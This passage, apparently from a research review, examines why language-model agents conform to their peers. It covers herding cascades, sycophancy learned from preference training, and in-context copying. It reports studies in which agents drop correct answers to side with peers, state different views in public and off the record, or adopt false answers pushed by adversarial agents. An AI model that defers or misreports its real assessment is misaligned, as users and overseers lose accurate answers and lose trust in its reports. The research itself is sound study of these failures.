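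The weights also imply an accuracy for each source. The models treated private signals with stated accuracies of 55%, 66.7% and 70% as if they were right 54%, 60% and 67% of the time. For a single peer, the implied figures are 58%, 61% and 65%. The models therefore adjusted too little to differences in their peers' accuracy. The large weight of 1.55 means only that they treated a 55% peer as a 58% one. This small overestimate fits the confidence they reported in the legal scenario, which was only 1 to 3 points too high.

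A model could make this error while trying to infer the truth. It may discount the claim that experienced lawyers barely outperform a coin flip, because experts in its training data usually do much better. Rounding could also contribute, since reporting 60% when 55% is correct roughly doubles the log-odds.

Neither point fully explains why a peer in the legal scenario counted for almost twice as much as a private signal of the same stated accuracy. Social pressure would explain it, but it doesn't fit the other scenarios well. Peers had slightly more weight than private signals in the medical scenario and clearly less in the investment one, although the accuracies in those two scenarios differ by only about 3 points. Such a small change in uncertainty is unlikely to reverse the order, so the wording of the scenarios probably matters. Each accuracy appeared in only one scenario, so the effect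 of uncertainty can't be separated from the effect of the story. Running the legal scenario at 70% and the investment scenario at 55% would separate them.

Zhong and colleagues leave the cause open. They suggest that the models may reproduce patterns in human writing, or may have learned in training that agreeing is safe. They also found no difference, in any scenario, between the weight the models gave to human peers and to AI peers, which they take as a sign of statistical habit more than social identity.

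### Model agents in sequence

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, prove that a sequence of model agents ends in an information cascade, in which all agents after a finite number choose the same action. In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review or a post that may contain hate speech, to a few simple features. A separate program, the Bayesian engine, combines those features with the earlier agents' decisions and chooses an action. The cascade occurs even if a limited number of agents also share what they read. They demonstrate the herding on real text data and derive a way to delay it, in which agents give up some privacy by sharing observations until the group's belief crosses a threshold.

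The proof depends on the Bayesian engine, which the designers built to update by Bayes' rule, so the language model never has to work out what an earlier decision reveals. The result shows what happens when agents follow the rule, but not whether a language model would follow it unaided.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, whose subjects were 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In every period, the traders state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. If a trader would buy in both cases, its signal doesn't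 affect its decision, as in a cascade.

In one version, the price stays at 50. Once buyers lead sellers by two, even a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 70 and buy. Herding was the best choice in about a third of decisions, but the models followed their private signals more than 99% of the time. In another version, where the price adjusts slowly to trades, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. Hansen and Lee call this behaviour rational, although following the earlier trades would often have earned more.

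The models' explanations suggest that they went wrong by relying too much on their own signals. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, as 70 or 30. Only 10% to 24% took account of the trading history, depending on the version. In a version where the price adjusts fully, four sales and one purchase had pushed it down to 15.52. Two traders would have bought even with a bad signal, because 15.52 is less than 30. But the sales were evidence that the asset was worthless, and by Bayes' rule it was worth only about 7 to a trader with a bad signal.

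The models could herd when the prompt gave them the conclusion of this reasoning. With the price fixed, Hansen and Lee told them when following the majority was optimal. It was optimal in 51% of decisions, and the models herded optimally in 44%. They may only have been obeying the hint, but their earlier failure to herd was evidently not a fixed refusal to follow others. All four models are now old, and a current one might do this reasoning without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, even in its extended thinking mode.

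*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) found a milder resistance to cascades in EXAONE Deep 32B, a reasoning model from LG. Agents running on the model decided in turn whether to buy a car after reading the earlier decisions and an advertisement tailored to them. They reacted too little to advertisements that agreed with their existing belief and too strongly to ones that contradicted it. Cascades therefore needed a stronger shared belief to start than Bayes' rule predicts.

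The agents' beliefs were self-reported numbers, but Arghal and colleagues checked that agents nearly always bought when the number was above 0.5 and declined when it was below. One weakness is that the agents' instructions, as printed, do not state how accurate an advertisement is. An agent may have overreacted because the text sounded more convincing than its intended accuracy justified.

People also rely too much on their own information. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker, which found that participants in sequential experiments followed their private signals more often than was best for them.

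Agents that choose in sequence can also fail to learn because the first agents' choices reveal too little. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment by Kremer and Debo, in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. No model reproduced all of the human results. The study suggests that later buyers may have been able to learn from others, but that the earlier choices available to them were distorted.

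Herding may still be common among model agents despite these results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found herding on popularity counts in all 13 models tested.

### How far the behaviour is Bayesian

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defends treating language models "as if Bayesian". On this view, the history in the prompt is data, and the model's output probabilities are a prediction based on it. The paper cites theory and experiments in which models learn from their prompts in approximately this way. That evidence comes from repeated, stable environments, where a model can observe how the other players behave, whereas an agent that meets unknown peers only once has no such record.

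This explanation fits fairly well when the prompt states how accurate the peers are. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested became more confident as the evidence grew, usually by about the right amount. The explanation fits less well when a model has to judge for itself how much a peer's choice reveals. Hansen and Lee's traders mostly ignored the actions they saw, from which they had to infer a signal. Zhong and colleagues' models, which did use what their peers said, were given direct answers to the question they faced. Peers in scripted-peer tests and debates also give direct answers, so models are more likely to take them into account.

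A model that counted its peers' answers and gave each a rough weight could make many harmful revisions. In Zhong and colleagues' three scenarios, a single peer moved the log-odds by about 0.3 to 0.6. If each of six unanimous peers had the same effect, together they would add 1.9 to 3.6, enough to overturn an answer that the model was 87% to 97% sure of. The experiment had only three peers, and in real models the effect may level off before six. But the calculation shows that a model could abandon many right answers without any tendency to please others, by treating six related answers as independent. Telling a model that its peers all relied on the same document would test this, because its confidence in their answer should then fall sharply.

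Some errors are not caused by peers. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision, as if the colours had kept their usual meanings. The reversal did not affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A model's stated beliefs can also be more accurate than its choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before the models chose between a safe and a risky asset. Cheerful images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed their estimates of the probability that it was good, which stayed close to the Bayesian figure. Stated confidence, which Zhong and colleagues measured, may therefore make a model look more Bayesian than its actions are.

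## Second explanation: the agent defers in order to agree

Companies train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' replies, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. A model trained this way may learn to agree even when it has no reason to think the other party is correct. According to the sycophantic deference explanation, agents conform because they carry this habit over to other agents.

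### How training can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. Further training makes the language model more likely to write replies that score highly.

The best-known evidence that this process rewards agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a model to satisfy these preferences sometimes made it less truthful. The models they studied are now old, but the problem also appeared in a later one. In April 2025, OpenAI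 withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with a user's false claim. In a simple case, every reply that agrees gets one score and every reply that corrects the user gets another. If d is the first score minus the second, then in the standard model of preferences:

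share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high scores. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, d is 0.41. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 7.6, so a model that agreed with the false claim 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterward. If 60% of raters preferred the correction, the rate would fall from 20% to 3%. Training on human preferences can therefore reduce agreement as well as increase it, which may help explain why instruction tuning lowered conformity in the small models described earlier.

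The effect also depends on how sure the model was before training. In the same example, a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time afterwards. Deference therefore predicts that models will conform most when they are unsure. Inference from others predicts the same, so the link between uncertainty and conformity isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Shapira and colleagues note that earlier evidence was mostly observational and left the cause unclear. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher, and this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. The mechanism applies to rewards learned from people's preferences. An accurate automatic check, such as a proof checker, does not reward agreement with a mistake.

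### From users to other agents

These results concern users, but the habit of agreeing may extend to peers, partly because software often delivers peers' messages in the same way as users' messages. In a debate, for example, the message that asks for a new answer also contains the other agents' solutions. A model that has learned to endorse whatever view its prompt conveys may not distinguish between a view the user holds and one the user has only passed on.

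However, a rater who likes to be agreed with has no obvious reason to reward agreement with a third party. A user who consults several agents may want them to disagree. Models also followed AI peers more often than human peers in the test of group labels. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the habit of agreeing with users transfers to peers, and these require a way to recognise deference.

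Suppose that an agent's log-odds of choosing its peers' option are the sum of four terms:

log-odds = b + e + c + s × v

The term b is the agent's leaning without peers, e is the weight of the peers' answers as evidence, and c is the pull of their words as text to copy. The last term, sv, is deference, where s is its strength and v is 1 if others will see the agent's choice and 0 if they will not. If the peers' answers stay the same, subtracting the secret choice from the public one cancels b, e and c and leaves only s. Deference should therefore make agreement more common in public than in private, and also when the vote affects the agent's evaluation or the agent will deal with the same peers again.

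An agent could be deferring even without such a difference, because raters see every reply they judge during training, so a model could learn to agree regardless of who is watching. Finding a difference would not prove that the habit came from preference training, because models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people behave at meetings and in secret ballots.

### Named and secret ballots

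*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested the first part of this prediction on a choice with no right answer. The model is one of 20 people voting at a meeting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gives it a "current private preference", such as the apple, and says that it informally asked some of its peers, who all preferred the banana. It then votes without explaining its choice. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times for each number of peers, and swapped the fruits so that a general preference for bananas would not look like conformity.

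They compared pairs of prompts that differed in one statement about the situation:

| What varied | Version expected to raise conformity | Opposite version | Models that conformed more in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The group sees each member's name and vote | The ballot is secret | 4 of 6: all but GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Evaluation | The vote will count in a performance review | It will not count | 5 of 6: all but Llama 3.1 8B |
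| Further dealings | The peers are regular teammates | The model will not work with them again | 4 of 6: all but the two Llama models |
| Information | The peers have seen the room's walls and lighting | They have not seen the room | 5 of 6: all but Llama 3.1 8B |

The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.1, the newest of the six, barely responded to a named ballot alone. Its conformity rose sharply when the vote would count in a performance review, and also rose when the model would keep working with its peers. Llama 3.1 8B showed no conformity in any of these comparisons.

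In the experiment, four models' votes depended on whether the model was told that others would see its vote. Inference from others does not predict this effect, because the peers gave their opinions before the vote, in the same words for the named and secret ballots. Those opinions may be useful evidence about which fruit the group would enjoy, but they are equally useful in either ballot. In-context copying doesn't predict the effect either, since the word "banana" appears equally often in both prompts.

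Bito and colleagues also gave models a record of past meetings in which others had repeatedly backed one speaker. Four models then followed this speaker more often than a speaker who was absent from the record. In another test, a new speaker wore a shirt of the same colour as the popular speaker's. Three models followed the new speaker more often than a speaker in another colour, one did the reverse, and two never conformed. A reputation for being followed may look like a sign of good judgment, so these results are weaker evidence about deference than the ballot results.

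### A condition or an instruction

The sentence about a performance review may act as an implied instruction. It doesn't include any information about whether the reviewer values agreement, and a real reviewer might prefer independence. A model that votes with its peers more often has to assume that the reviewer values agreement, perhaps based on stories about offices. It may be writing the vote that a cautious employee would cast in such a story.

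The opposite sentence, "This vote will not be used in your performance review", may be an instruction too, since it suggests that the model can vote as it likes. Llama 3.1 70B already followed its peers in every trial of the plain named ballot, so its rate could not rise further. If it conformed more with a review than without one, the sentence ruling out a review must have lowered its conformity. Bito and colleagues count the model among the five that responded to evaluation, although they also say that its 100% rate made the effect impossible to measure.

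The prompt also assigned the initial preference. A model told that it prefers apples gives up very little by voting for bananas, whereas a student in Asch's experiments had to contradict what he saw to agree with the group. The results show how a model handles a preference it was given a few lines earlier, so they are not evidence that it would try to please the group by abandoning an answer it had worked out itself.

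*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) goes further by giving its dissenting agents both a private belief and the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." In a test with GPT-4o mini, conformity stayed between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. Because the goal includes fitting in, this rate partly measures how well the agents followed instructions.

Bito and colleagues' evidence is also weaker than 120 trials would suggest. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next word almost every time, so repeating a prompt adds little information. The prompts they printed all concern the same two fruits. Several topics, each with several wordings, would make a stronger test.

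### Differences inside the model

Just before Llama 3.1 70B voted, Bito and colleagues also recorded its activations, which are the numbers the network computes at each layer. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the secret ballot from those for the named ballot to get a vector for publicity. They did the same for informed and uninformed peers to get a vector for information.

Bito and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose rapidly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different internal representations in the earlier layers, though they describe the analysis as ongoing.

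The difference between the vectors may come from the wording alone. One pair of prompts differs in a sentence about names and votes, and the other in a sentence about walls and lighting. A model that never conformed would probably also produce different vectors, because the calculation compares prompts rather than conforming and non-conforming votes. Paraphrasing each sentence would help test this, as would adding a control pair that differs in something unrelated to pressure or information, such as the colour of the ballot paper.

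*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing two ideas within the same prompt. One question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. The answer depends on an intermediate step, Spain, which nobody mentions. The model answers correctly alone, and then three scripted peers all give the same wrong capital. As the model begins its second answer, Ni and Zou decode its activations into a ranking of words. They measure how often the unstated country is among the top 100 and subtract how often an unrelated country is.

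Among agents that adopted the wrong answer, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's own earlier answer could have kept the country active, so Ni and Zou repeated the test with that answer hidden. The differences were then 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25, in the same order. Hiding the answer also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%, so most of this model's resistance depended on seeing its earlier answer.

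An agent that gives in can therefore still represent a step toward its original answer. This fits deference, but an agent that had come to trust its peers might represent the same step, because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia. Ni and Zou note that a model can compute the step from the question alone, and they call it a represented premise, not a belief.

### Scoring sycophancy in debates

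Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, measured sycophancy in debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and mixtures of the two. They define sycophancy as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. GPT-5 mini scored agents in these debates from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). On CommonsenseQA, the everyday-knowledge questions, this score correlated strongly with how often agents abandoned correct answers during disagreements (r = 0.902).

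Yao and colleagues conclude that debates often fail because agents echo one another, but their measures of failure and echoing overlap. They had GPT-5 mini score echoing by looking for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one will often fit that description, whatever caused the change. The scoring instructions also refer to "moderate copying" and "significant copying", so the score cannot distinguish deference from in-context copying. Yao and colleagues attribute the echoing to training, but they did not compare models trained in different ways.

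Another problem is that their measure of "disagreement collapse" counts every debate in which at least one agent was right at first but the agents did not all end up right. This includes debates in which the agents never agreed, which are not a sign of too much agreement. For two copies of Llama on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 86.4%, but this figure does not separate pairs that settled on a wrong answer from pairs that still disagreed.

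Yao and colleagues tested this more directly by varying how agreeable the agents were. They wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA across all combinations, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Without any such prompt, they scored 83.6%. On the harder MMLU-Pro exam questions, the largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, in debates between Llama and Qwen.

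Telling agents to be agreeable can therefore make a debate less accurate, but making them less agreeable did little to improve on ordinary debates between copies of one model. As with the payoff prompt, this is only weak evidence that deference is not the main reason those debates fail.

### What agents answer in private

The other predicted sign of deference is a gap between public and private answers. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), mentioned earlier for its result on allies, tested for this gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo, now obsolete. Groups of five agents, each playing a person from a different country, discussed survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion and was told that the others would not see either answer.

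In debates where one agent disagreed with the other four, the dissenter returned to its original opinion in private 46.5% of the time. These agents expressed a different opinion during the debate at an average rate of 0.43. Baltaji and colleagues interpret these cases as conformity under peer pressure because the agent's public statement differed from both of its private answers.

Their results for unanimous groups cast doubt on this interpretation. When all five agents had started with the same opinion, those that still held it afterwards had expressed a different one at an even higher rate, 0.71, although they had no opposing majority to please. In these groups, 29% of agents changed their private answer, compared with 53.5% of lone dissenters. GPT-3.5 Turbo's opinions were evidently unstable, and the agents that summarised the discussions sometimes made mistakes. After debates, 15.6% of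 private answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything an agent had said.

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah et al., 2026) found a much clearer gap in ten newer models. Two agents discuss a promotion, a political bill or a manuscript submission. Their roles give them reasons to disagree, and the prompt never tells them to agree. At each turn, an agent first gives an "off the record" answer that the other agent will never see, then a public one.

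Without added context, the public and off-the-record answers of the agent under study differed in 2.8% of turns. They differed in 39.9% when the prompt described a past or future relationship that made it advantageous to agree publicly or disadvantageous to disagree. When the context supported the agent's own position, they differed in only 0.5%. The other agent's answers hardly diverged in either case. The effect therefore depended on what the added context implied, not just on the length of the prompt or the words "off the record".

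The models differed widely, as these examples show:

| Model | No added context | Past relationship favours agreement | Future relationship favours agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

In one off-the-record reply about the promotion, an agent wrote that it had publicly sided with the committee to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence insufficient. This is close to what deference predicts, but the agent also wrote the private reply for a described audience, and a story about a junior colleague who depends on a sponsor strongly suggests that the colleague has private reservations. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn against treating these replies as privileged access to what a model believes.

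In factual discussions, agents can instead adopt a false answer privately without endorsing it publicly. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) placed one or three adversaries in groups of ten agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. The adversaries repeated a plausible false answer. After each round, the other agents answered the question in a separate, private call. With three adversaries, these agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the right answer privately endorsed the false one publicly in only 2.3% of their turns.

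Part of this gap arises because an agent can take part in a chat without stating an answer but must give one when asked privately. However, agents with the right private answer openly rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, while those with the false answer endorsed it in only 34.3%. The private question also included an instruction to use the discussion, so agents might only have been reporting what the group thought. When Huang and colleagues asked for the agents' own view instead, the share ending with the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%.

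Public deference cannot explain these private errors. Inference from others could explain them, since an agent may have taken the adversaries' confident claims as evidence. In-context copying could too, because the private prompt still contained the recent discussion. The adversaries were also outnumbered, so at first an agent would not have pleased a majority by agreeing with them.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, varied the pressure to agree in a task where each agent holds only some of the clues. Agents that had privately disagreed with the majority stated its answer more often when instructions emphasised cohesion and less often when instructions emphasised honesty. Mansuri and colleagues call this "withholding" dissent, but their count also includes agents whose private answer had changed to match the majority's. Forcing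 agents to state their private answers made discussion more beneficial for groups using GPT-4o mini, but not for groups using the other three models tested this way, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose public and private answers already agreed.

Agents agreed more in public than in private mainly when the prompt described a relationship in which disagreement had bad consequences or told them to value cohesion. The prompts in ordinary debates and most scripted-peer tests do neither, so these results give little reason to think that agents there made harmful revisions because others would see their answers. None of the experiments compared the gap between public and private agreement in the same model before and after preference training, which would test whether that training causes the gap.

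## Third explanation: the agent repeats what is in its context

A model could conform by copying answers from its context, even if it doesn't weigh its peers' answers and has no tendency to agree. If copying were the whole explanation, a wrong answer would have the same effect whether it was attributed to a panel of professors or to no one.

### How a model copies

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt (Olsson et al., 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. It does so even in meaningless sequences of random tokens.

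Suppose a prompt contains "The answer is B" and the model has begun its reply with "The answer is". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that copying the letter takes two layers. In the first, each position picks up information about the token just before it, so the position of "B" records that "is" came before it. In the second, an induction head at the latest "is" attends to that position and raises the probability of "B". This circuit does not use the speaker's name or job title.

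Models can also copy meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of head, which copies whole words instead of single tokens. When the researchers disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and had it repeat a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. Disabling the second type made the model worse at translating and naming synonyms, but not at copying verbatim. An agent that imitated a peer's cheating but wrote its own code might therefore still be copying, though not token by token.

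Copying competes with what a model remembers from training. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this competition with prompts that make a false statement, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then begin the same sentence again. The model can finish it with the copied word or the remembered one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that favour the remembered fact. Campregher and colleagues found that these heads also make a true word less likely when the prompt has stated it, which shows that they suppress copying in general.

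The two models tested, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, are old and far simpler than current assistants. But if models resist their peers in the same way, a model that resists wrong answers will also resist right ones. Hao and colleagues saw this pattern in their debates when a prompt encouraged independence.

### The same answer with and without a speaker

Hu and Qu tested whether the speaker matters. They first had six models answer questions from seven question sets. They then inserted six lines asserting the wrong option the model had rated most likely, and asked again. The lines were bare assertions, assertions by numbered people, remarks by named peers ("Alice: I'm fairly sure the answer is B") or the answers of a panel of expert professors. In other runs, all six lines asserted the right option.

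| Who asserts the answer | Right answers lost after six wrong lines | Right answers lost after six right lines | Wrong answers corrected after six right lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 25.7% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 16.2% | 63.4% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 15.7% | 78.4% |

In the re-ask control, the models lost 10.3% of their right answers. They lost 19.7% when six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully", replaced the assertions. The speaker-free floor, the rate of harmful revision that remains when the prompt names no speaker, was 66.5%.

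The increase over the re-ask control was 69.1 points for the expert panel and 56.2 points for the bare lines, so about 81% of the panel's effect occurred without a speaker and the other 19% needed the panel. Attributing the lines to named peers added almost nothing, and attributing them to numbered people reduced the effect.

This calculation probably understates the role of the speaker. The models lost 25.7% of their right answers even when the bare lines asserted those answers, which neither copying nor inference would predict. Some of the floor must therefore come from a general disturbance caused by the inserted text. One way to remove it is to subtract the loss after six lines asserting the right answer from the loss after six asserting a wrong one. Another is to use the average probability that moved to the wrong option, which Hu and Qu report as 0.21 for the bare lines, 0.29 for named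 peers and 0.37 for the panel.

| Measure of the effect | Share that needs named peers | Share that needs the expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful revision above the re-ask control | Under 1% | 19% |
| Harmful revision after wrong lines minus harmful revision after right lines | 19% | 36% |
| Probability moved to the wrong option | 26% | 43% |

On every measure, more than half of the effect needs no speaker, but an expert panel contributes more than the headline rates suggest.

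The effects also varied between models. Numbering the people raised the rate of harmful revision from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 42.0% to 48.5% in Gemma-2-9B. It lowered the rate in the other four, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%. The rate with the expert panel exceeded the floor in all six models, by 1.6 to 29.7 percentage points. Most of this increase came from introducing the speakers as a panel of professors. On questions where the models were initially less than 90% sure, the word "Expert" alone added 1.9 points, and the introduction added another 8.8.

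### What the controls rule out

Paraphrasing the six bare lines left the floor almost unchanged, at 65.9%, which is evidence against the idea that agents copy an exact phrase. But in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate fell from 62.1% to 37.7%, so exact wording may matter more there. The paraphrases kept the option's letter, as in "Option B is correct", so they do not rule out the possibility that repeating a letter simply makes the model more likely to choose it.

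When the answer asserted in the lines was an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D, harmful revision fell to 15.2%. This control shows that answer-like text does not by itself change a right answer. It cannot show whether models would copy a letter that was not on offer, because Hu and Qu calculated each answer from the probabilities of the real options only. A model that was about to write "E" would have been scored on its preference among A to D, and could have appeared to keep its right answer.

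The format of the replies is better evidence against token copying. The models had to put their answer after the word "judgment" in a fixed template, and their first answer, which was right, was still in the conversation in the same template. An induction head in the strict sense would have matched the new template to the old one and favoured the first answer, making the models less likely to change it.

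Hu and Qu also hid the options from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so that there was no letter to copy. GPT-4o mini judged whether each free-form answer meant the same as the right one. The assertions raised harmful revision by 26.5 points, less than half of their effect in the main experiment. The overall rate was 75.4%, higher than the floor in the main experiment, but the re-ask control was already at about 49%. Adding the expert panel raised the rate by only 2.1 points.

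Hu and Qu also varied how the prompt described the source of the lines. With the same two models and six identical lines, the rate of harmful revision was 97.0% with no description, 98.9% when the prompt attributed the lines to a retrieved reference, 91.5% when it attributed them to a person, and 52.0% when it called them an unrelated random string. Describing the lines as random therefore cut harmful revision by nearly half, although the wrong letter still appeared six times.

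The other half is harder to explain as inference, since text labelled as random should carry no weight. Perhaps the models disregarded the label because "The answer is B" is plainly not a random string. Across all six models, a "corrupted log" containing the wrong answer still produced 67.7% harmful revision, about the same as the bare lines, while a retrieved reference produced 80.4%. The models gave bad sources less weight than good ones, but still far too much.

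### One line repeated, or several speakers

Copying should grow stronger with repetition. An agent that weighs evidence should learn nothing from a second copy of the same line, but should be more impressed when a second person independently gives the same answer. Hu and Qu compared the two in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where the re-ask control was 7.5%:

| How the wrong answer was repeated | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
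|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bare line each time | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

More copies of the line made it less effective, whereas copying should make it more effective. With a single line, the model usually adopted the wrong answer, even though that answer had appeared no more often than its own first answer. The results for distinct speakers fit inference up to three speakers, but the fall at six does not. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines may start to look like tampering. Six bare lines produced 74.7% here but 97.0% in the test with source descriptions, on the same models and question sets, so the exact rates are also unstable.

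*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) also found that repeating a conclusion more often has little effect on how persuasive it is. In one test, persuading messages had a fixed length and contained only their conclusion, repeated a varying number of times, and meaningless padding. These messages still persuaded other models, and the conclusion's position made little difference either.

Repetition can still mislead a model that has to choose between sources. Hu and Qu report that *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) showed that repeating a claim can outweigh the credibility of its source. Telling OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models to consider credibility weakened this bias, but not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources.

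Newer models differ in how much their answers depend on whether reports have separate origins. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports and varied whether the reports rested on separate observations or repeated the same one. This changed how often GPT-5.4 chose a given answer by 70.2 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.7 by 55.0 points. GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, changed by only 0.7 points. It relied instead on each source's past accuracy, and its choices reversed completely when the experimenters swapped two sources' records. It may have treated the record as decisive, so that the number of separate observations had no influence.

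### Acceptance without much weighing

A model can accept a claim without copying its tokens, by using the claim as information about the question. Like the floor, acceptance can persist when the claim is paraphrased and can change with how its source is described.

A model that accepts the answer may still be inferring from others. Even in the speaker-free condition, it could take "The answer is B" as a claim from an answer key, a search result or the user who supplied the prompt. This might explain why numbering the people lowered the rate in four models, since the label makes an apparent fact read as somebody's opinion. Hu and Qu also favour the inference explanation.

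If so, the models weighed the evidence badly. Six bare wrong lines overturned between 52% and 70% of first answers to which a model had given a probability above 99%. Even six independent peers, each right two times in three, would multiply the odds in favor of their shared answer by only 64, which is not enough to overcome odds of more than 99 to 1 against it. The probabilities may exaggerate how often the models were right, so the error may be smaller. Three right and three wrong bare lines should roughly cancel out, yet they caused harmful revision in 44.3% of cases. Gemma-2-9B lost more right answers to this balanced set (57.9%) than to six wrong lines (42.0%).

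Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer a formula that may help explain these reversals. For a proposed answer and any alternative to it:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + φ

Here φ is how strongly the new text favours the proposed answer, and w is the weight of the model's earlier view. A Bayesian agent has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured w between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models. With w = 0.4, odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer shrink to about 6 to 1 before the new evidence is counted. A claim that favours a wrong answer by 7 to 1 would then overturn the right one. The formula also implies that a model more easily adopts a wrong answer that it already found plausible. This fits Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's test, where conformity toward remote answers was weak.

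An agent may repeat a peer's mistake even when it can recognise the mistake. Kawada and Kellis found that, on problems with logical constraints, models rejected invalid answers when asked to check them but adopted 93% to 100% of those same answers when solving the problem. The checking and solving took place in separate trials, so the models may not have checked the answers while solving.

An experiment on two small models separates acceptance from at least one kind of pattern completion. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for weights that contributed to giving in to a user's unsupported doubts or wrong suggestions. They set 1,000 of these weights, out of billions, to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, even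 when those sources were right.

The models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, which requires finding and continuing a pattern. If accepting a claim were the same process as continuing a pattern, this ability should have declined too. But the test did not include verbatim copying, so it distinguishes accepting a claim only from this kind of pattern learning, not from copying in general.

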